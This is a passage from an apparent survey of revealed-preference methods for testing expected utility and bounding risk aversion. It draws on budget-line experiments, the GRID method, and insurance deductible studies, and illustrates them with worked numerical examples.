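Some of this relationship may come from the measure itself. Suppose a very risk-averse person with a budget of 16 wants (4, 4) at prices (1, 3), but clicks slightly off target and gets (3.7, 4.1). If the states are equally likely, they hold more of the expensive asset, so we must change the relative price by a factor of 3 to explain the choice. Minimal e is therefore at least 2, even though swapping the two amounts would have saved them only 5 percent. A less risk-averse person, who wants much more of the cheap asset, can make an error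 of the same size and still hold more of the cheap asset.

Minimal e was closely related to whether people bought relatively less of an asset when its risk-neutral price was higher. Those who did so consistently were typically much closer to expected utility. People who bought more of an asset that cost more and was no more likely to pay out were far from expected utility. Younger people, people with higher cognitive ability and people in work were closer to expected utility. Men and people with more education or higher incomes were also closer in some of the three experiments.

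The experiment with unknown probabilities had a similar overall result. Most subjects passed GARP, but the vast majority failed SEU, both among students in the laboratory and in a panel of US adults. They responded to prices in the direction SEU predicts, but not consistently enough to satisfy it. Distance from SEU was more weakly linked to personal characteristics in this experiment. Older and less educated subjects were not necessarily further from SEU, and Echenique and colleagues found only a weak relationship with financial literacy.

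### Why exact tests reject most people

A useful test must have power, meaning that people who don't follow the theory usually fail it. With two rounds, power can be low. In the table above, a subject who picks the second bundle at random from the budget line has a 50 percent chance of passing the test of expected utility. Each extra round is compared with all the earlier ones, so 25 rounds give 300 pairs, and a random chooser has little chance of passing.

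More rounds also make the test harder to pass for people who follow the theory but make small mistakes. As the observed amounts move closer together, the slopes the researcher ranks become nearly equal, and a small mistake can reverse their order.

Someone with logarithmic utility and a budget of 12, facing two equally likely states, should buy (6, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (6, 2.86) at prices (1, 2.1). If they instead buy (6.2, 2.9) and (5.8, 2.95), they fail the exact test, because they bought more of asset 2 and less of asset 1 when the price of asset 2 was higher. But minimal e for these two choices is only about 0.025, which is too small to be a good reason to reject expected utility.

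*Goodness-of-fit in optimizing models* (Varian, 1990) argues that conventional significance tests are too strict, and that for most purposes in economics it matters more whether departures from a model are large enough to have economic consequences. By this standard, the share of people who pass an exact test is weak evidence for or against expected utility, and the size of minimal e is better evidence.

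The size of minimal e can also mislead. Like the CCEI, it depends on the worst violations, so one careless click can make a mostly consistent person look far from the theory. Echenique and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to such outliers. They also developed a statistical test that allows for random error, under additional assumptions about that error. The test rejected expected utility for a moderate share of people.

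An experimenter can't detect every departure from expected utility by offering more budgets at the same probabilities. Kubler and colleagues give an example of a person whose utility curve changes with the probabilities of the states. While those probabilities stay fixed, this person makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer. To detect the difference, the experimenter has to vary the probabilities as well as the prices.

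We also can't tell from a large minimal e why someone departs from the theory. They may make random mistakes, have a utility curve that is not concave, or weight probabilities in a systematic way. Under rank-dependent utility, for example, a person may give extra weight to whichever state pays less. Their beliefs then seem to change from round to round, but the change follows a rule based on which of the two holdings is larger. Minimal e allows beliefs to shift in any direction, so it can't distinguish this rule from random error.

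## Bounds on risk aversion without a formula

Without a formula for utility, a researcher can usually find only a range for a person's risk aversion. The way to calculate and interpret this range depends on how many choices there are and how many mistakes the researcher allows for.

### What a single choice implies

Two states are equally likely, and a budget line runs from 100 tokens in the first state to 50 in the second. Someone who buys 50 tokens for the first state and 25 for the second has a utility curve half as steep at 50 tokens as at 25. Their relative risk aversion therefore averages 1 between these amounts on a logarithmic scale, but it could be close to zero over most of the interval and very high over a short stretch.

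Varian (1988), in *Estimating Risk Aversion from Arrow-Debreu Portfolio Choice*, narrowed this down by assuming that risk aversion changes in only one direction as the sums grow. Suppose absolute risk aversion never rises, which is close to an assumption Varian described as widely accepted. Average absolute risk aversion between 25 and 50 tokens is ln 2/25, or about 0.028, so it is at least 0.028 at 25 tokens and at most 0.028 at 50. Multiplying by the amounts gives relative risk aversion of at least 0.69 at 25 tokens and at most 1.39 at 50. A researcher could instead assume that relative risk aversion only rises or only falls, but Varian saw much less agreement about that.

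Heufer (2014), in *Nonparametric comparative revealed risk aversion*, compares two people's risk aversion without estimating a coefficient for either. He uses Menahem Yaari's 1969 definition, under which one person is more risk averse than another if the second accepts every gamble that the first prefers to a sure sum. If one subject buys 50 and 25 tokens on the line above and another buys 33.3 in each state, the first has shown she prefers the gamble to the sure amount, and the second has shown the opposite. Heufer extends such comparisons to whole sets of choices and applies them to the Berkeley data.

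Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2026) point out in *Bounding risk aversion* that some of these comparisons are inconclusive. Their own method gives numerical bounds, works for any number of choices and doesn't require risk aversion to change in only one direction.

### The narrowest range that explains every choice

Relative risk aversion can also be written as

−x u″(x)/u′(x) = −d ln u′(x) / d ln x.

If we plot the logarithm of the slope of u against the logarithm of x, relative risk aversion is the rate at which the plot falls. Under CRRA the plot is a straight line. If relative risk aversion always lies between ρL and ρU, then for any amount x and any larger amount y,

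ρL × ln(y/x) ≤ ln u′(x) − ln u′(y) ≤ ρU × ln(y/x).

Demuynck and Hjertstrand illustrate this with one choice over three states. The payoffs are about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, with logarithms of 1, 2 and 3. The logarithms of the risk-neutral prices are 4, 3.5 and 2.5. (The paper prints 2 for the last one, but its calculation requires 2.5.) By the slope condition, ln u′ falls by 0.5 between the first two payoffs and by 1 between the last two. Since ln x rises by 1 each time, relative risk aversion averages 0.5 over the first interval and 1 over the second. It must therefore be 0.5 or lower somewhere and 1 or higher somewhere, so the narrowest possible range is 0.5 to 1. A smooth curve has to go slightly outside this range because its slope can't change abruptly at the middle payoff, but the excess can be as small as we like.

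Choices from different rounds can widen the range further. Suppose that, with two equally likely states, a subject buys (8, 2) at prices (1, 4) and (7, 3) at prices (1, 1.5). Fitting CRRA utility to each choice separately gives coefficients of 1 and 0.48. The two choices also imply that ln u′ falls by ln 4, or 1.39, between 2 and 8, but only by ln 1.5, or 0.41, between 3 and 7. The remaining fall of 0.98 must occur between 2 and 3 and between 7 and 8, where ln x rises by only 0.54 in total. Relative risk aversion therefore averages 1.82 over these two stretches, and the narrowest possible range is 0.48 to 1.82.

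With more rounds, linear programming can find the range. The unknowns are ρL, ρU and the logarithm of λ for each round, where λ is again the utility of an extra unit of money. The program minimizes ρU − ρL subject to the two inequalities above for every pair of neighbouring amounts. An experiment with 25 rounds and two states has 50 amounts, so at most 98 inequalities. If all payoffs are positive, the program has a solution whenever the choices pass the exact test of expected utility with a concave u.

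Demuynck and Hjertstrand prove that the range has zero width exactly when CRRA fits all the choices. A similar program for absolute risk aversion uses the amounts instead of their logarithms, and its range has zero width exactly when CARA fits. For the three-state choice, this program gives a range of 0.079 to 0.107. If the subject's beliefs are unknown, the program treats their logarithms as additional unknowns and remains linear. A researcher can also look for the narrowest range over only some amounts, such as those between 20 and 60 tokens.

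The program finds the least variation in risk aversion that could explain the data, so the person's actual risk aversion may vary more. For example, the choice of 50 and 25 tokens gives a range of zero width at 1, although many curves with widely varying risk aversion would lead to the same choice. A low ρU therefore means that some curve with low risk aversion throughout fits the choices, but the person's actual risk aversion may still exceed ρU.

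### Results for 1,182 Dutch adults

Since most people fail the exact test, Demuynck and Hjertstrand allow for errors in much the same way as minimal e does. They multiply each price by a factor θ and minimize

φ × (ρU − ρL) + (1 − φ) × Σ(ln θ)².

The researcher chooses the weight φ, between 0 and 1. A low weight favors small price distortions, and a high weight favors a narrow range. This formula sums the squares of all the distortions, whereas minimal e depends on the largest one.

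Demuynck and Hjertstrand used data from *Who Is (More) Rational?*, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues. The 1,182 subjects, all members of a representative Dutch household panel, each made 25 choices on budget lines drawn in the same way as at Berkeley. The two states were always equally likely. The table gives the results for four weights.

| Weight φ | Median ρL | Median ρU | Mean ρU | Median width | Mean width |
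|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.00002 |

(The paper's text gives 1.08 as the median upper bound at the lowest of these weights, but in its table that number is the median width.)

The average price distortion, measured as the distance of θ from 1, rises from about 21 percent at a weight of 0.01 to 28 percent at 0.99. Demuynck and Hjertstrand conclude that the bounds are tight for the vast majority of subjects, and that relative risk aversion is mostly low but varies a lot between people.

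### How much depends on the weight

At high weights, the program allows errors large enough to make almost anyone's choices fit constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), so the narrow ranges at those weights are not evidence that people have CRRA. At φ = 0.9, the program will accept an increase of up to 9 in the sum of squared errors to narrow the range by 1. Spread evenly over a subject's 50 prices, an increase from 0 to 9 would mean multiplying or dividing every price by about 1.5.

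Even a weight of 0.25 creates some of this pressure, since the program will still accept an increase of 1/3 in the sum of the errors to narrow the range by 1. The weight also has no natural scale, because the range and the errors have different units. An experiment with 50 rounds would have twice as many errors to add up, so the same weight would put less emphasis on narrowing the range.

The price distortions are better evidence about constancy. Going from almost no emphasis on narrowness to almost complete emphasis raises the average distortion by about seven percentage points, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe as moderate. So for these data CRRA does not fit much worse than a free concave curve, though both fit poorly. When even the best concave curve requires average distortions of 21 percent, moderate changes in a person's risk aversion would be hard to detect. Demuynck and Hjertstrand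 don't report a simulation of subjects with CRRA utility who make errors of realistic size, which would be useful for checking whether their distortions rise by as much as those of the real subjects.

*Relaxed Optimization* (De Clippel and Rozen, 2020) studied the same 1,182 people with its own measure of how far relative prices have to change. It found that departures from expected utility with a concave u mostly reflect departures from maximizing any utility function over lotteries. After applying the measure to randomly generated choices, De Clippel and Rozen also concluded that the experiment, in which the probabilities never change, is poorly suited to separating expected utility from more general preferences over lotteries. A subject's range may therefore partly reflect something other than the curvature of u, such as extra weight on the worse outcome.

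At φ = 0.25 the ranges are wide. The lower bound is zero for more than three quarters of the subjects, so for most of them the program can't rule out stretches over which utility is linear. Demuynck and Hjertstrand still consider the upper bound informative. On the line from 100 tokens to 50, concavity alone implies that the subject buys at most 33.3 tokens of the more expensive asset, which leaves two thirds of the line possible. If we also knew that relative risk aversion never exceeded the median upper bound of 1.18, the limit would fall to 26.3 tokens, leaving just over half. The gain from the upper bound is modest and depends on treating ρU as a true limit on the person's risk aversion.

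### Why the coefficients are low

The way the program handles errors also tends to lower the coefficients. When the range has zero width, and the states are equally likely, minimizing the squared distortions is the same as choosing ρ to minimize the sum over all rounds of

[ln(p₁/p₂) + ρ × ln(x₁/x₂)]².

The program fits relative prices to relative holdings, whereas a regression based on the CRRA demand equation fits relative holdings to relative prices. The two give the same coefficient if CRRA fits perfectly, but otherwise the program's is lower. For the subject who chose (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (7, 3) at prices (1, 3), the regression gives 0.89 and the program gives 0.72.

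The experimenter draws the prices at random, so a subject's mistakes are probably unrelated to them. Such mistakes add variation to the holdings, which pulls the program's coefficient towards zero but leaves the slope in the demand regression correct on average. This is true even if the subject makes mistakes by misperceiving prices, because the holdings then depend on the misperceived prices, not the recorded ones.

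In an extreme case, a subject ignores the prices and is equally likely to click anywhere on the line. If the experimenter draws the end points of the lines evenly from the permitted range, the demand equation gives this subject a coefficient of about 1, and the program at a high weight gives about 0.4. The second number is not far from the Dutch median of 0.32, so a coefficient of that size alone is not evidence of mild risk aversion. But random clicking would require average price distortions of more than 40 percent, so most of the Dutch subjects must have responded to prices in a more orderly way.

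Coefficients near zero are also ambiguous. At φ = 0.9, about 10 percent of subjects have bounds very close to zero, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand read as a sign of risk neutrality. But if an extremely risk-averse subject always takes equal amounts in both states, ln(x₁/x₂) is zero in every round, so ρ drops out of the formula above and zero fits as well as any other value. If this subject's clicks are slightly off target, the estimate can be zero or very high, depending on chance.

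The program for relative risk aversion requires positive holdings in both states, but truly risk-neutral subjects put everything into the cheaper asset. When a payoff is zero, a smooth u that explains the choice has zero relative risk aversion there, so the lower bound is automatically zero. Demuynck and Hjertstrand don't explain how they treated zero holdings in the Dutch data. Corner choices are rare in those data, so the treatment probably matters little for the medians, but it could matter for the subjects who look risk neutral.

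### Comparison with other estimates

The median of 0.32 is somewhat below the median CRRA coefficient of 0.48 in the Berkeley experiment. The Berkeley model also has a disappointment-aversion parameter, which accounts for some of the reluctance to take risks. With expected utility alone, the Berkeley CRRA estimates would generally have been higher and the gap larger. The two experiments had different subjects, but the direction of fitting could also explain part of the difference.

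*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates from 166 papers on prospect theory. This theory, like rank-dependent utility, lets people weight probabilities, and it treats gains and losses separately. The average CRRA coefficient for gains was 0.33 (95 percent credible interval 0.31 to 0.36), a closer match to the Dutch median. The agreement is probably partly a coincidence, because these studies estimate probability weights separately from utility, while Demuynck and Hjertstrand attribute all risk aversion to the utility curve.

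Imai and colleagues also found that how a study asked its questions predicted the coefficients better than any other study characteristic. For example, lists of choices gave less curved utility than separate choices between two lotteries, although other differences between the studies may have contributed. A low average across experiments therefore doesn't establish that people have a stable coefficient of about 0.3 that any good method would find.

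Demuynck and Hjertstrand compare their results mainly with the values that macroeconomists assume in their models, which are usually 2 or more. They note that their estimates are close to the mean of 0.71 that Raj Chetty inferred from labour supply in 2006. They also cite research that infers risk aversion from how households' consumption responds to financial returns. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, combined 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to favour large or statistically significant results, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. The working paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports that researchers most often assume a value of 10 in their models.

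These values apply to risks to a household's consumption, while the Dutch coefficients apply to risks to laboratory payoffs, with all other wealth set to zero. This difference remains without a utility formula because the bounds, like CRRA coefficients, depend on outside wealth.

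## Dropping concavity as well

Someone who buys insurance and also plays the lottery avoids some risks and seeks others. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained this behaviour with a utility curve that is concave over some sums of money and convex over others. A person with such a curve can always maximise expected utility and still fail a test that also requires concavity.

Polisson, Quah and Renou's *Online Appendix to Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* gives an example of a person who faces two equally likely states and has the utility function u(x) = (x − 4)³, which is concave below 4 and convex above. At prices (1, 1.5) and with a budget of 1, this person buys about 0.83 of asset 1 and 0.11 of asset 2. At prices (1, 1) and with a budget of 64, they buy only asset 1, choosing (64, 0). No concave u explains both choices, because a person with a concave u would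 accept (64, 0) at equal prices only if u were a straight line up to 64, and would then have bought only asset 1 at the first prices.

In Goeree and García-Pola's lottery experiment, fewer than a third of the pairs of answers were consistent with concavity. This is another reason to test expected utility without assuming concavity.

### Comparing each choice with a finite grid

A subject who chooses one point on a budget line turns down infinitely many others. If u is concave, a researcher can show that none of them is better by checking the slope condition at the chosen point. Without concavity, a bundle can satisfy the slope condition and still be worse than another bundle further along the line.

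Polisson, Quah and Renou found a way to make the number of comparisons finite in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty* (working paper 2017, published 2020). Their method is now called GRID, for "generalized restriction of infinite domains". The researcher lists every amount that the subject chose in any state and any round, adds zero, and forms a grid of all the bundles that combine these amounts. The researcher then looks for a utility number for each amount, with larger amounts getting higher numbers. In every round, the chosen bundle must have at least as high an expected utility as every affordable bundle on the grid, and a strictly higher one than any that costs less than the full budget. If the probabilities are known, these conditions are linear inequalities.

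To see why the grid is enough, suppose we give every sum of money the same utility as the largest listed amount that doesn't exceed it. Any affordable bundle then has the same expected utility as the grid bundle we get by rounding both amounts down, which is also affordable because it costs no more. A choice that beats all the affordable grid bundles therefore beats everything on the budget line. This utility function has flat parts and jumps, but Polisson and colleagues prove that a continuous, strictly increasing function can always replace it.

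We can apply this to the subject who chose (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (7, 3) at prices (1, 3), whose choices no concave curve explains. The listed amounts are 0, 2, 3, 7 and 8. After we leave out bundles that are obviously worse than another affordable one, only one comparison remains in each round. In the first round the subject could have bought (3, 3) for 9 instead of 12, and in the second (8, 2) for 14 instead of 16. The conditions are

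u(8) + u(2) > 2u(3)

u(7) + u(3) > u(8) + u(2).

Utilities of 0, 2, 3.5, 7 and 8 satisfy both, since 10 is more than 7 and 10.5 is more than 10. Expected utility therefore explains the choices once we drop concavity.

### What the curve looks like

These five numbers don't determine the shape of the curve. The square roots of the five amounts also satisfy both conditions, although a person with square-root utility would not make these choices. The curve cannot be concave everywhere between the listed amounts.

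If we join the five points with straight lines, the subject would prefer (8, 2.67) to (7, 3) in the second round. One curve that works adds a point with a utility of 2.5 at a payoff of 2.75 and rises by 0.2 per unit above 8. On this curve, utility increases slowly from 2 to 2.75 and very steeply from 2.75 to 3, as if the subject were keen to reach 3.

A single such target is plausible, for example if 3 is the price of the bus home. But an experiment with 50 rounds and two states can have 100 different chosen amounts, and GRID allows a steep stretch just below each of them. Polisson and colleagues leave out concavity so that a failure is evidence against expected utility itself, not an added assumption. This also makes a pass weaker evidence, because the only curves that fit the choices may have many steps that nobody would expect in a real person's preferences.

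### Stochastic dominance and efficiency scores

Few subjects pass any of these tests exactly, so Polisson and colleagues give each subject a score for each model. They calculate it like the CCEI, by cutting all budgets until the model can explain the choices. For the most general model, in which people maximize any increasing utility function over bundles, the score is the CCEI. A more restrictive model cannot have a higher score.

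A useful model between this general one and expected utility requires choices to respect stochastic dominance. One bundle stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a probability of exceeding every sum of money, and a higher probability for some sum. Expected utility, disappointment aversion and rank-dependent utility all imply that people never choose a bundle that another affordable bundle dominates. Nishimura, Ok and Quah published a test of this in 2017. In the earlier single-purchase example, someone buys (2, 5) for 12 although the equivalent (5, 2) costs only 9, so the dominance score is 0.75, while the CCEI is 1.

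Researchers usually count subjects as consistent if their scores are above 0.90 or 0.95, which is lenient. In the example with (8, 2) and (7, 3), a person with CRRA utility and ρ = 0.8 could have reached the same expected utility by spending about 3 percent less in each round. The score for CRRA is therefore at least 0.97, so the subject counts as consistent with CRRA even though the exact test rejects CRRA.

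### Results from three two-asset experiments

Polisson and colleagues analysed the Berkeley experiment, the Dutch panel of 1,182 adults and an experiment by Halevy, Persitz and Zrill. The last had 207 subjects, mainly undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, who each chose from 22 budget lines with equally likely states. The table gives the share of subjects who reach a score of 0.95.

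| Model | Berkeley, equal odds | Berkeley, unequal odds | Dutch panel | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility over bundles | 68% | 63% | 45% | 86% |
| Respects stochastic dominance | 49% | 57% | 23% | 75% |
| Rank-dependent utility | 49% | 52% | not given | 75% |
| Expected utility | 38% | 26% | 21% | 74% |
| Expected utility with concave u | 21% | 11% | 17% | 50% |

In the Berkeley and Dutch data, about half of the people who roughly satisfy GARP also roughly fit expected utility. In the British Columbia data the share is 86 percent, but that experiment had fewer rounds, which makes the test easier to pass.

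At a threshold of 0.95, adding concavity removes 15 of the 93 Berkeley subjects, 4 percent of the Dutch panel and 24 percent of the subjects in British Columbia. At 0.90, it lowers the pass rate in British Columbia only from 82 to 73 percent, which suggests that many of the subjects removed there at 0.95 are not far from a concave curve.

To check that the Berkeley results weren't due to the flexibility of the test, Polisson and colleagues generated random choices that satisfied stochastic dominance at the same threshold. At 0.95, about 1 percent of these simulated subjects passed the test of expected utility with equal odds and none did with unequal odds. At 0.90, the figures were 13 and 0 percent. The real subjects passed much more often, so most of them were not passing by luck.

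Disappointment aversion explains few of the people who don't fit expected utility. In the Berkeley group with unequal odds, it explains only two more of the 46 subjects than expected utility does at 0.90, and no more at 0.95. Rank-dependent utility explains 15 more at 0.90 and 12 more at 0.95. The difference comes from how the models treat the two probabilities in this group, 1/3 and 2/3. Disappointment aversion requires a person to give the worse outcome too much weight at both probabilities or too little at both, while rank-dependent utility also allows too much weight when its probability is 1/3 and too little when it is 2/3.

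Polisson and colleagues found that this second pattern, which is common in other research on probability weighting, accounts for all 15 subjects at the 0.90 threshold with only modest distortions. Weights between 1/3 and 0.45 for a probability of 1/3, and between 0.55 and 2/3 for a probability of 2/3, are enough. But with only 46 subjects in the sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of subjects whose choices require rank-dependent utility at this threshold runs from about 20 to 48 percent.

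When the states are equally likely, disappointment aversion and rank-dependent utility are the same model. It explains none of the other Berkeley subjects at 0.90 and five more at 0.95. Three choices adapted from an example by Polisson and colleagues illustrate what it can add. A subject buys (3, 3) at prices (1, 2), (5, 5) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 9) at prices (3, 1). In the first round (5, 2) was affordable, and in the second (3, 9) was, so under expected utility

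2u(3) ≥ u(5) + u(2)

2u(5) ≥ u(3) + u(9).

Adding these gives u(3) + u(5) ≥ u(2) + u(9). But in the third round the subject chose (2, 9) when (3, 5) would have cost less, which requires the opposite. No increasing u can explain these choices, whether it is concave or not. Rank-dependent utility can explain them if the worse outcome gets a weight of 2/3. The subject then chooses a safe portfolio until one asset is more than twice as expensive as the other.

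### An experiment with three assets

In the Dutch panel, 396 people satisfy stochastic dominance at 0.90, and all but 12 of them also fit expected utility. This could mean that people who avoid dominated choices follow expected utility, or that two assets are too few to distinguish expected utility from stochastic dominance alone. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an experiment with three equally likely states and three assets.

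Dembo and colleagues recruited 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA. The procedure was the same as in the first Berkeley experiment, with 50 decisions per subject, except that subjects clicked on a three-dimensional picture of a budget plane. They used GRID for expected utility, so they did not assume concavity. The figures for 0.90 come from an earlier version of *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2021).

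| Model | Score above 0.90 | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing utility over bundles | 76.8% | 63.1% |
| Respects stochastic dominance | 48.2% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 36.9% | 16.1% |

At 0.95, only about a quarter of those who satisfy GARP also fit expected utility, compared with about half at Berkeley with two assets.

Under expected utility, the amount in one state doesn't affect how a person trades off the other two. This restriction doesn't apply with only two assets, so adding a third makes the test harder to pass. For example, someone who prefers (6, 2, 1) to (4, 3, 1) must also prefer (6, 2, 9) to (4, 3, 9). Under rank-dependent utility the preference can reverse, because replacing the 1 with a 9 makes the 2 and the 3 the worst payoffs, so they get more weight.

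Dembo and colleagues measured the gain in power with simulated subjects who chose at random but never violated stochastic dominance. More than 80 percent of them had an expected utility score above 0.90 with two assets, compared with just over 20 percent with three. The two-asset figure is much higher than the 13 percent that Polisson and colleagues found for equal odds, because the simulated subjects in the latter study had to satisfy dominance only at the 0.90 threshold and so made larger mistakes. So with two equally likely states, a high expected utility score may show little more than that the subject avoids dominated choices.

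### Which axioms people violate

For 143 of the 168 subjects, the dominance score fell further below 1 than the expected utility score fell below the dominance score. Dembo and colleagues conclude that most people depart from expected utility mainly by choosing inconsistently or choosing dominated bundles, and much less by violating the independence axiom. If that is right, rank-dependent utility and similar models can explain little more than expected utility does, because they relax only independence.

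The comparison probably understates violations of independence. Each score depends on the most serious violation, so a smaller one can go undetected. Suppose a subject makes one dominated choice that requires cutting budgets to 90 percent, and also violates independence in a way that a cut to 92 percent would remove. Both scores are 0.90, so comparing them does not reveal the violation of independence. Dembo and colleagues found no gap between the two scores for 65 subjects, but some of these subjects may still have violated independence.

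They also compared their subjects with simulated subjects who had similar dominance scores but otherwise chose at random. The real subjects were closer to expected utility at every level of the dominance score. This comparison is better evidence for expected utility, since large mistakes would hide violations of independence in both groups. It fits the idea that many people roughly follow expected utility and make errors, some of which lead to dominated choices.

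Their statistical test adds less evidence. For each subject, they drew 1,000 sets of 25 rounds from the 50, averaged the scores and then resampled the 1,000 results. The larger shortfall was statistically significant for 142 subjects. But this procedure mostly measures how precisely they estimated the average for one set of 50 choices, not how much the result would change if the same person made 50 new ones.

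The third asset also allowed a test of models in which preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. If people chose this way, some would violate GARP without ever contradicting themselves in a direct comparison of two bundles, but none of the subjects did.

Many earlier experiments did find violations of independence, most famously the Allais paradox, in which people's choices between two lotteries change when the experimenter alters a part that both lotteries share. Dembo and colleagues cite a review of 81 experiments which found that the paradox is fragile and appears mostly with small probabilities or large hypothetical prizes. Their experiment had neither, and every state had a probability of 1/3. It is therefore good evidence about ordinary portfolio choices, but not about choices involving rare events.

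### The costs of assuming less

GRID is harder to compute when the probabilities are unknown. Its inequalities then contain sums of beliefs multiplied by utilities, and taking logarithms doesn't make them linear, although it does for the slope condition. Polisson and colleagues suggest trying one belief at a time. If probabilities vary in steps of one percentage point, this takes up to 99 linear tests with two states, 4,851 with three, and about 157,000 with four. The search can also miss a belief that lies between the steps.

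The grid also grows quickly. Fifty rounds with two assets give up to 101 amounts, including zero, and about 10,000 bundles. With three assets, there can be 151 amounts and more than three million bundles, although most are unaffordable or obviously worse than others.

Without concavity, a researcher can also infer much less about choices the subject hasn't made. In the earlier extrapolation example, concavity capped the value of an even chance of 500 or 1,500 at 1,000. Without it, the value can be anything between 500 and 1,500.

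Polisson and colleagues measured this loss with the British Columbia data. After choosing from the budget lines, each subject made nine choices between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely payoffs. Rank-dependent utility implied a definite preference in 949 of the 1,863 cases (51 percent) with concavity, but in only 78 (4 percent) without it. The experimenters had designed the lotteries so that two ways of estimating a subject's preferences would disagree, which made these choices unusually hard to predict.

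In an easier exercise, for Berkeley subjects with scores above 0.90, Polisson and colleagues compared a bundle each had chosen with another that cost 10 percent less. Using the subject's other 49 choices, they could rule out a preference for the cheaper bundle in 83 percent of cases without assuming concavity and in 96 percent when they assumed it.

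## Field data from insurance and auctions

In a budget-line experiment, the researcher sets the prices, usually knows the probabilities and watches each person choose 25 or 50 times. Someone who buys car insurance chooses about once a year from a few options, at prices that hardly change, and the researcher doesn't know how likely the buyer thinks an accident is. Bidders in an auction know how much the object is worth to them, but the researcher doesn't.

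These gaps create an identification problem. Data identify a utility function if no other function the researcher allows would lead to the same behaviour. If several functions would, more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, and the researcher must accept a range of answers or add an assumption. Most studies of field data assume a formula for utility, and often formulas for other things as well.

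### What one deductible implies

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays the rest. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer. The insurer set its regular deductible at half the regular premium, up to a cap. Customers could pay 6 percent more for a deductible 40 percent lower. About 18 percent of customers chose the lower deductible, 81 percent took the regular one and 1 percent took one of two higher ones.

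Suppose the regular premium is $900. The regular deductible is then $450, and the customer can pay another $54 to lower it to $270, which saves $180 per claim. A risk-neutral person pays the $54 only if they expect more than 0.3 claims a year. The average was 0.245 claims a year, and at that rate the low deductible saves only $44.10 a year.

Customers could cancel at any time, so Cohen and Einav treat the choice as a commitment for a very short period. A person with wealth w and λ expected claims a year is then indifferent if

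54 × u′(w) = λ × [u(w − 270) − u(w − 450)].

If λ is 0.245, someone who takes the low deductible must have a utility curve that is on average at least 1.22 times as steep between w − 450 and w − 270 as at w. Under CARA, the coefficient must then be at least 0.00056 per dollar. Under CRRA, it must be at least 5.5 if w is $10,000 and 56 if w is $100,000. For someone who takes the regular deductible, these numbers are upper bounds.

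Concavity alone gives a similar answer for small losses. It implies that the absolute risk aversion of someone who takes the low deductible averages at least 0.00045 over the $450 below w. The formula adds little here unless the researcher wants to say something about larger losses. The person's belief about λ matters much more:

| Expected claims per year | CARA coefficient that makes the two deductibles equally good |
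|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0019 |
| 0.20 | 0.0011 |
| 0.245 | 0.00056 |
| 0.30 | 0 |

### From single choices to a distribution

One choice can't show whether a customer is risk averse or expects many accidents. Cohen and Einav therefore estimate how both characteristics vary across customers. They assume that customers know their own claim rates, that claims follow a Poisson distribution, and that claim rates and absolute risk aversion are jointly lognormal.

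Cohen and Einav then use the numbers of customers with no claims, one claim, two claims and so on to estimate how much claim rates vary. They use the deductible choices to estimate how much risk aversion varies, which is possible because similar customers faced different menus. The menus differed because the insurer changed its cap several times and experimented with its price formula for six months. According to Cohen and Einav, this variation can identify the distribution of risk aversion without an assumption about its shape, but only over the range in which the thresholds move. Outside that range they rely on the assumption that the distribution is lognormal.

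They find that the median customer is almost risk neutral towards bets of about $100, but that a person with the average coefficient of risk aversion would be indifferent to an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $56. The $56 figure uses a quadratic approximation to utility, and under CARA it rises to $77. With annual income as a proxy for wealth, average relative risk aversion is about 97 with the quadratic approximation and 44 with CARA, while the median in the main model is below 0.5.

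The average is so sensitive because the customers who took the low deductible had no lower one to choose. Their choices put a lower bound on their risk aversion but no upper bound, so without an assumed distribution the average could be arbitrarily high. Cohen and Einav calculated how low it could be by treating everyone with a regular deductible as risk neutral and everyone with a low one as just indifferent between the two. The average coefficient fell to about a fifth of the main estimate. A person with that coefficient would be indifferent to taking a gamble with an even chance of gaining $100 or losing $88.50. Most of the main estimate therefore depends on the assumed distribution.

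The estimated correlation between unobserved accident risk and unobserved risk aversion depends even more on the formulas. It was 0.84 in the main model, but close to −1 when Cohen and Einav replaced the Poisson distribution with one that makes repeated claims much rarer. The average and spread of risk aversion hardly changed.

### Curvature or distorted probabilities

In the models so far, people overpay for insurance only because their utility function is curved. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) also allows people to give a claim more weight than its probability. It uses the choices of 4,170 US households that bought three types of cover: for car collisions, other damage to the car, and damage to the home.

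A menu with three deductibles can help show whether a household pays for more coverage because it overweights the chance of a claim or because its utility is concave. In one example, a household has a 5 percent chance of a claim and pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible. It would pay up to $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. A household with linear utility would do this if it gave the claim a weight of 10 percent, and so would one that used the correct 5 percent and had a coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.00222. But to lower the deductible again to $250, the first would pay up to another $25 and the second only $18.61.

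This calculation relies on a quadratic utility curve. If we assume only concavity, payments of $50 and $18.61 imply that the weight on a claim is at most 18.61/250, or 7.4 percent, because an extra dollar is worth at least as much after a loss as without one. Any lower weight, even a very small one, also fits the payments if the curve gets steep enough over the first $250 of losses, and the payments don't show how much steeper it gets there. The researcher gets exactly 5 percent by assuming that the quadratic curve also holds over those $250.

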